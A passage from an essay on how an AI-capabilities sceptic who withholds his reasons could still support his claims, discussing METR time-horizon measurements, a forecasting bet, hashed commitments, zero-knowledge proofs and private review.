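The discussion also showed that disclosing reasons can let readers see what a disagreement is about, even if it doesn't resolve it. The essay's author shared a preliminary document on the technical question, and a critic soon found the number he thought was responsible for most of their disagreement. The document gave a 99 per cent probability that training a human-level AI would take more than 10,000 times as many lifetimes as the Go-playing program AlphaZero had needed games. The critic put the probability at about 50 per cent and pointed out that the document itself described the estimate as mostly guesswork. If the document had stayed private, readers would have known only that the author expected AGI later than the critic did.

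Six years later, one participant wrote that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that its promoters had been right about the direction of events, whatever their incentives. This supports the promoters' prediction but not anyone's secret reasons for it, because a prediction can come true for reasons its author never thought of.

A commenter suggested that people who can't share everything could publish their overall probability and say how much of it rests on private technical views and how much on reasoning they are willing to share, such as how often similar predictions have come true. For example, a researcher might say that public evidence alone would make them 50 per cent confident that LLMs will fall short, and that private reasons raise this to 90 per cent, which implies a likelihood ratio of 9 for the private reasons. Readers could then argue about the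 public part and decide how far to discount the rest. If the private part had a ratio of only 1.2, they could safely ignore it.

The compromise lets readers see how much they are taking on trust. It doesn't make the private part more credible, and a breakdown this precise would often imply more accuracy than is justified. Byrnes could give such a breakdown without describing any mechanism, although he might find it hard to tell which of his conclusions came from public evidence and which came from his theory of the brain.

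### Whether anyone could know

The reader who questioned Byrnes in 2024 thought LLMs might well fail, but doubted that anybody could know this in advance. That doubt is a serious problem for a conclusion stated without reasons. Goldman requires an expert to hold a substantial number of true beliefs about the subject, so knowing a little more than everyone else isn't enough. If nobody can yet know whether LLMs will reach transformative AI, nobody is an expert on the question, however clever or honest they are.

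The size of this effect is easy to illustrate. Suppose that if the question can be answered today, a well-informed researcher will say that LLMs fall short 60 per cent of the time when it is true and 10 per cent of the time when it is false. If it can't be answered today, the researcher will say so 30 per cent of the time either way. A reader who gives a 20 per cent chance to the question being answerable should use a likelihood ratio of

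$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.36}{0.26} \approx 1.4,$$

which moves them from 30 per cent to 37 per cent. A reader who gives an 80 per cent chance to its being answerable should use a ratio of about 3.9 and move to 62 per cent. They can hear the same sentence from the same person and reasonably come away with very different beliefs.

A mechanism would also help with this, because it would show what sort of fact could settle the matter before anyone runs the experiment, which is what the 2024 reader had asked for. Byrnes has since published one such fact, if his argument about imitation learning is sound. The argument does not establish his larger claim, so a sceptic can accept it and still doubt that anyone knows whether LLMs will become transformative.

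Byrnes's noncommittal tone in 2024 was compatible with this doubt. His flat statement in 2025 requires readers to trust him more, even with the caveat that he could be wrong.

### Which claim he isn't defending

The reader who pressed Byrnes in June 2026 about the meaning of "LLMs" didn't object to undefended opinions, but wanted "more clarity on which opinion you weren't defending". An argument usually makes clear which systems its conclusion covers, because its premises apply only to some systems. Without the argument, readers have to work this out from the wording of the conclusion alone.

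How credible a claim is depends heavily on its wording. A reader might give a 95 per cent chance that text prediction alone won't lead to transformative AI, 60 per cent that LLMs with much more reinforcement learning won't become superintelligent, and 30 per cent that nothing developed step by step from LLMs will be dangerous. Someone who announces that "LLMs won't get there" could mean any of these. The weakest version tells the reader almost nothing new, while the strongest would be a major claim.

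Much of the apparent disagreement in the rest of the exchange came from this. The reader fully agreed with Byrnes that there would be a new paradigm before overwhelming superintelligence, but wasn't convinced that AI needed one to reason as well as people do. Another commenter basically agreed with Byrnes that the LLMs of 2026 were bad at inventing new paradigms, but thought there was a fairly smooth path from those models to dangerous AGI, which companies could follow within several years.

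When Byrnes retracted the word "plateau", he also changed what would count as evidence against him. He now compares LLMs to chess engines like Stockfish, which keeps getting much stronger with each version but isn't going to take over the world.

Suppose a reader who gives "LLMs will fall short" a 39 per cent chance of being true then sees three more years of rapid progress. If the claim means that progress will level off, those years might have a 20 per cent chance of happening if it is true and an 80 per cent chance if it is false, so the reader should drop to about 14 per cent. If it means that one essential ability will stay out of reach while everything else improves, those years may be equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and the reader should stay at 39 per cent. The revised claim is a better statement of what Byrnes believes, but a novice can no longer check it against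 the most visible evidence, and Byrnes hasn't published a complete list of the abilities to watch instead.

Navaie proposes that the evidence required for a claim should depend on how people use it. For early conceptual work, he asks researchers to label conjectures clearly, record their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. For empirical claims that steer research agendas, he also asks for an analysis plan, full reporting of results and the materials needed to replicate them. Byrnes generally labels his conclusion about LLMs as an undefended opinion, so he meets the most important requirement for a conjecture. But readers who choose a research topic or oppose a pause because of his conclusion are treating it as more than a conjecture.

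## Supporting the claim by predictions, commitments and trusted readers

A researcher who won't publish an argument can still give people some reason to believe its conclusion. He can make predictions and let events test them, publish a sealed text and open it later, or let a few trusted people read the argument and report on it. Byrnes mostly hasn't done these things, but other sceptics have, and their experience shows how well these methods support a claim.

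### Progress since the 2023 post

Byrnes called himself a plateau-ist in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has a measure that covers the period since. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR puts GPT-4's horizon at about 3.5 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and its successor, Opus 4.6, about 12 hours in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling about every four and a half months. In May 2026 METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

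This surprised even people who work on the measurements. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee reviewed forecasts made in January for the whole of 2026 and found that those about software engineering were already much too conservative, with ten months left in the year. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 long tasks at least some of the time.

These results count against the 2023 claim as Byrnes worded it. In a footnote to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he assumed that LLMs were far enough ahead of other approaches that they would either plateau soon or "win the race". He let readers substitute the weaker claim that LLMs would slow down enough for another approach to win. On METR's measure, LLMs have neither plateaued nor slowed that much in three and a half years.

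The measure has weaknesses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 made their progress on tasks of one to four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Readers discussing Opus 4.5 noticed that it did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, which shouldn't happen if longer tasks are harder. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14 hours, which a commenter on *METR's 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy more than ASI* dismissed as noise from a task set that had become too easy. These problems are good reasons to distrust the difference between 12 hours and 14, but they can't account for a 200-fold increase.

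Progress can also look very different outside software. METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models see poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Someone who predicted in 2023 that LLMs would be slow to learn to make coffee would have been right so far.

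### The retraction of "plateau"

When Byrnes retracted the word "plateau" in June 2026, he basically stood by the rest of the post. He said he should have described a school of thought in which LLMs may or may not keep improving at some things but "will definitely always be bad at other things", and will never become transformative without those other things.

Byrnes saw one way to defend the old word, using the chess engines he had compared LLMs to. On a test made up of equal parts chess puzzles and sports trivia, an engine that solves a share $c$ of the puzzles and none of the trivia scores $c/2$. Its score levels off at 50 per cent, however strong it becomes at chess. But Byrnes concluded that the word had been a poor choice and blamed sloppy thinking.

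The retraction fits his theoretical doubts of 2023, which never implied that LLMs would stop getting better at programming. Other sceptics had already worked this out. In 2025 a LessWrong commenter wrote that LLMs were "not on track to hit any walls" and would keep improving at the same things as long as developers kept supplying more data and computing power, but that they weren't heading towards AGI. The commenter was willing to bet that METR's horizon would reach eight hours by 2027, and thought it might do so in early 2026. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026. Someone can doubt LLMs in the way Byrnes now describes and still predict their progress well.

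The corrected claim is hard to test because Byrnes hasn't listed the "other things" that LLMs will always be bad at. "Always" also means the claim can never come true on a particular date, though it could turn out to be false.

Another commenter raised this problem in the 2025 exchange, objecting that there must be something LLMs weren't improving at, or were improving at too slowly. The sceptic named scientific innovation, and expected scores on a simple benchmark of it to rise but lag far behind other abilities. They also expected LLMs to run out of data and computing power before their horizon reached one month. If METR's horizon continued to double every four and a half months, it would grow from 12 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, by July 2027. METR would need much longer tasks to measure a horizon that long, but the sceptic has at least named a result that would prove them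 wrong.

Byrnes finds it hard to do the same. In a later discussion, he said that his beliefs about the limits of LLMs come from theory and that he struggles to turn them into concrete things LLMs will never do. He wrote down no predictions in 2021 about how far LLMs would get in mathematics or hacking, and he suspected that any he had made would have been poor. When he does give examples, he chooses extreme ones, such as founding a company and running it as chief executive until it makes a billion dollars a year, or developing language, science and the world economy from scratch, as people did over thousands of years. He admits that these may be harder than killing everyone, so an LLM could cause a catastrophe before doing anything that would prove him wrong.

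His timeline of 5 to 25 years is no easier to test, because he allows for an earlier or later arrival, so almost any date would fit. The date would also be weak evidence about LLMs, since superintelligence could arrive in 2035 with or without them. In 2023 he was slightly more definite, writing that plateau-ists could feel pretty good that transformative AI wouldn't arrive that year, and that it probably wouldn't arrive in 2024 either. He was right, but most people who expected LLMs to succeed were also right about this.

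Byrnes deserves credit for admitting that the old word was wrong, but not for the new wording fitting the progress since 2023, because he chose that wording after seeing the progress.

### New theorems and new concepts

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on LessWrong, made a more specific claim in 2026. OpenAI had announced that one of its models had produced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of a $1 million prize. Ruthenis accepted OpenAI's account for the sake of argument, but still thought every mathematical result from AI so far was "conceptually stale". He described them all as counterexamples or similar constructions, which took enormous labour to get right but combined known pieces in predictable ways. He saw nothing like "move 37", the move with which DeepMind's program AlphaGo astonished expert Go players in 2016.

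The order of the results also surprised Ruthenis. New concepts can be small, so if LLMs could form them, he would have expected some small ones to appear before a result this large.

Byrnes largely agreed, and suggested how to recognise the difference. A mathematician who enters an unfamiliar field is confused for weeks or months and comes out with a new vocabulary and new ways of thinking. Other people go through the same process when they try to understand great mathematical work. He didn't think the mathematics produced by LLMs had required this, since experts with the right background understood it immediately unless the company hid the model's reasoning or explained it badly.

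This lets outsiders check by asking mathematicians how long a result took to understand. The test is imperfect, since Georg Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are larger than others contained a very new idea, yet a student can follow it in an afternoon.

At least one person had drawn the distinction a year earlier, which is some evidence that sceptics did not invent it after the fact to avoid admitting defeat. In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in one of his proofs. A LessWrong commenter responded that LLMs might become useful for proving or disproving conjectures, but not for coming up with new mathematical concepts. If Ruthenis is right about the results since then, this prediction has held up.

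The claim will soon face a harder test. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the model behind the Navier–Stokes result, many with proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians can now search them for even one small new concept.

Even a clear win for Ruthenis would give only limited support to the claim Byrnes made in 2023. Ruthenis thinks present-day AI could be revolutionary, potentially on the scale of the industrial revolution, which would make it transformative under Karnofsky's definition. But he denies that it will lead to runaway progress far beyond human ability. He also admits that "novel" and "stale" probably don't capture the real difference exactly.

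Byrnes told Ruthenis that it wasn't obvious an AI would need new concepts to cause human extinction. LLMs have already absorbed nearly everything people had worked out by the time of their training. Byrnes leaned towards thinking new concepts would be necessary, which would be good news, but he hadn't thought about it very hard.

Ruthenis had hesitated to publish his essay, partly because he worried that it might shake the AI companies' conviction that they were on the right track and send them looking for new ideas. He decided to "err on the side of candor". He had no secret mechanism to protect, so he was worried only about the effect of the conclusion.

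### A bet on METR's measure

Cole Wyeth took a bigger risk than either of them. He studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that no real computer could run. In 2025 he suspected that much of the recent progress in LLMs was an illusion caused by fitting models too closely to benchmarks. He trusted METR to expose this before horizons reached eight hours, and he bet *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, that horizons would level off below that length.

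Wyeth conceded after METR published its score for Opus 4.6. He wrote that for a couple of months he had expected to lose, but that the score still surprised him. Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty.

The two had agreed on something that a third party would measure, so there was little to argue about afterwards. But they were betting on a fairly small difference. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

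$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours and an 80% horizon of about half an hour, which makes $\beta$ about 0.6. The curve then gives it a 43 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task. Wyeth was ahead while that figure was 43 per cent and lost when it passed 50. If they had bet on the 80% horizon instead, eight hours would have been much further away.

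Wyeth now thought very short timelines were more likely than not, and he began moving towards research that could produce results sooner. He had already suspected that his expertise in theory might be less useful for forecasting than direct experience with the models. He also thought optimism had kept him from seeing the AI companies as competent adversaries who could overcome the obstacles he hoped would stop them. Some of his other predictions had held up, such as that it would be difficult to get models to reason in internal numbers instead of words.

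The reader who shares Byrnes's view of in-context learning similarly reported that the view's naive implications had made their predictions worse. In both cases the theory may have been partly right, because a model can lack an ability that people use for a task and engineers can still find another way to get the task done. Forecasting from a theory of LLMs therefore also requires predicting what the companies will try, and alignment researchers have no special expertise in that.

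This makes track records harder to interpret. Wyeth's loss is some evidence against doubts like Byrnes's, because both men approach the subject through theories of learning. It would be unfair to trust Byrnes more than Wyeth just because Byrnes has no comparable loss. In 2023, Byrnes described his forecasting record as "basically nonexistent".

People can also bet against a crowd instead of one opponent. In *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, a sceptic linked to a prediction market on whether METR's trend would hold and asked readers to put money into it. The sceptic had already predicted that the trend wouldn't hold. The price in such a market combines the opinions of everyone who trades. Someone with secret reasons could move it while revealing only which way they had bet. But a market needs plenty of money for its price to mean much, and a LessWrong user who offered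 a market on Wyeth's bet warned that it had very little.

### What a prediction gives away

A good test of a missing ability also gives developers a target. One LessWrong commenter had this worry about METR's measure, though they found it helpful for thinking about timelines. They said that working independently on long research tasks was almost the last thing they wanted companies to optimise.

A METR employee replied that companies already believed in self-improving AI and were explicitly aiming for it, while the public didn't believe in it. The public therefore learned more from the measure than the companies did. If it had been driving investment, companies would have been asking METR how to make their models act more independently, and their plans would have included targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. As a precaution, METR also didn't publish a leaderboard or colour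 its chart by company.

The reply is persuasive for an ability that every company already wants. It would be less persuasive for an ability that nobody had thought of, because a test would have to describe the ability, and the description could reveal the missing ingredient. Byrnes could safely bet on the linear-algebra experiment, because he has already proposed it in public. But if his unpublished theory implies a more unusual test, he may not be able to announce that test without revealing the theory.

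Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests a safer kind of prediction. The essay distinguishes software that developers can build in many small steps from software that needs clever ideas or a careful understanding of the whole. AIs can work through the first kind by trial and error but have more trouble with the second. A sceptic could predict that this gap will still exist in 2029 without explaining its cause. Developers would learn nothing from the prediction, since they already see the gap every day.

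### Sealed texts

A researcher who can't announce a prediction can commit to it without revealing it. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Saturn seemed to consist of three bodies. He wanted credit for the discovery but also more time to observe, so he sent the astronomer Johannes Kepler a jumble of 37 letters. Galileo later rearranged them into a Latin sentence meaning "I have observed the highest planet to be triple." If a rival had announced the same thing in the meantime, Galileo could have shown that he was first.

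He was also wrong, since Saturn is a single planet with rings that his telescope couldn't resolve. Later in 1610 he used another anagram to record, correctly, that Venus has phases like the Moon. Kepler couldn't have told from the jumbled letters which discovery was real.

Another weakness of anagrams is that the same letters can spell different messages. Kepler rearranged the first one into an announcement that Mars has two moons, which happens to be true, although nobody saw the moons until 1877. A less honest astronomer than Galileo could have waited for somebody else's discovery and then looked for a solution that matched it.

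Today a researcher can use a cryptographic hash function instead. SHA-256, for example, turns a text of any length into a string of 256 bits. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The researcher publishes

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $m$ is the secret text, $r$ is a long random number, and the bars mean that one is written after the other. Years later the researcher publishes $r$ and $m$, and anyone can run the function to check that they produce $c$.

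The random number is essential if the text is short. Suppose Byrnes published the hash of a single phrase naming the missing ingredient. A developer could hash every technical term in a machine-learning textbook and check for a match in less than a second. If 256 random bits came before the phrase, the developer would have to guess those too, which is infeasible.

Such commitments would have settled some small questions about the sceptics. The commenter who claims to have predicted in 2015 that neural networks needed flexible routing of information could have proved having done so. Byrnes could later show whether the "[????]" in his 2025 footnote stood for a word he was withholding or for something he didn't know. Navaie recommends a related practice for whole projects, in which researchers publish a list of their files' hashes so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed.

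A hash proves that a text existed by a certain date and, if the researcher signed or posted it, who had it. It doesn't prove that the text is true or even that it makes sense, so a reader who must decide this year whether to support a pause learns nothing from it about whether LLMs will fail.

Sealed texts also make it easy to cheat. A researcher could seal 64 of them, each naming a different research direction, and later open only the one that turned out to be right. Readers should give credit only if the researcher said at the start how many texts there were and eventually opens them all.

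Choosing when to open the text is also hard. Byrnes could wait until somebody else discovers the mechanism, but he expects superintelligence to follow within two years at most, which would leave him little time to use his improved reputation. If his idea is wrong, the discovery may never happen, and he would never have to reveal his mistake. He could avoid this by promising to open the text in, say, 2036 whatever happens. But if the idea were right and still undiscovered by then, he would have to break the promise or publish a dangerous idea.

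### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a statement is true without revealing why. They call this a zero-knowledge proof. As an illustration, suppose that Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they are different. Ben holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were really the same colour, she could only guess, and she would have a one-in-two chance of being right. Her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be

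$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

After 20 correct answers, Ben can be almost certain that the balls are different, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

Practical systems do the same for mathematical statements. For example, someone can prove that they know a secret input that makes a certain program produce a certain output. This works because the statement is exact and a computer given the secret could check it directly. "LLMs will never become superintelligent" isn't this kind of statement because it depends on facts about brains, on what engineers will try, and on what counts as superintelligent. A zero-knowledge proof hides a proof that already exists, so Byrnes would first need a formal proof of the claim.

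The proposed limit on how many learning steps a transformer can imitate in one pass is closer to a mathematical claim. In principle, someone could prove such a theorem without revealing the working. But the theorem wouldn't settle whether real companies could get around the limit.

A researcher who had built a better learning algorithm could offer stronger evidence by proving that a hidden program had learned a video game from a thousandth of the usual data. This proof would be very dangerous because it would be so convincing. Every AI company would learn that such an algorithm existed, much as security experts learned from Kaminsky's announcement that there was a flaw to find. Byrnes can't do this because he has only a theory, and he wouldn't want to.

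### Trusted readers

Of these substitutes, only private review has somebody else examine the argument. Byrnes thanked two people for critical comments on a draft of his 2023 post but didn't say whether they had seen the ideas he left out. He could ask a few people to read those ideas and say publicly what they thought.

The third level of Navaie's proposed disclosure ladder, access for vetted outsiders, is a formal version of this. The committee he proposes must include the researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert, and its members sign each decision by name. Anyone may challenge a decision, and at least half of the people who hear the challenge must be new.

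This would stop a researcher from being the only judge of their own secret. But Navaie's committee decides whether releasing something would be harmful, and readers also want to know whether the argument is good. Reviewers could answer the two questions separately. If they thought the argument was strong and harmless to release, the researcher could publish it.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) shows that a review can tell readers more than whether the reviewers approve. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from AI that automates research was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It also recommended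 that Anthropic survey more staff and offer them finer-grained answer options. People who trusted METR learned that the conclusion was probably right, but that Anthropic's report didn't give enough evidence for it.

METR could test the model, though. Reviewers of Byrnes's theory would have only his argument and their own judgment, and he might need several people to cover both machine learning and the cortex. Their approval would be much weaker evidence than the argument's survival through years of public criticism, because a small group can easily miss a flaw that an outsider would notice.

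Every additional reader also makes a leak more likely. If each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 6 per cent with three readers and 18 per cent with ten. Readers can also cause harm without breaking a promise, because they can't forget a convincing account of what LLMs lack, and it may influence which projects they choose.

This is especially awkward because many of the people who know most about LLMs work for the companies that build them. If a senior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic said Byrnes's argument had changed their mind, outsiders would have strong reason to take it seriously. But Byrnes would be especially reluctant to convince such a person. He could choose academics or retired engineers instead, but they would know less about the newest systems.

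A researcher who chooses the reviewers could ask only friends, or could show an argument to ten people and mention only the two who liked it. It would help to name the reviewers before they read anything and to publish every verdict. The researcher could also publish a hash of the text the reviewers read, so that nobody could later pass off an improved version as the one they approved.

Reviewers could be useful even without deciding whether LLMs will fail. One discreet person who knows the machine-learning literature well could read a few pages from Byrnes and tell him whether his idea had already been published, as many of the supposed infohazards that Millidge heard had been. This might take a few days. If the idea had been published, Byrnes would have much less reason to keep his argument secret.
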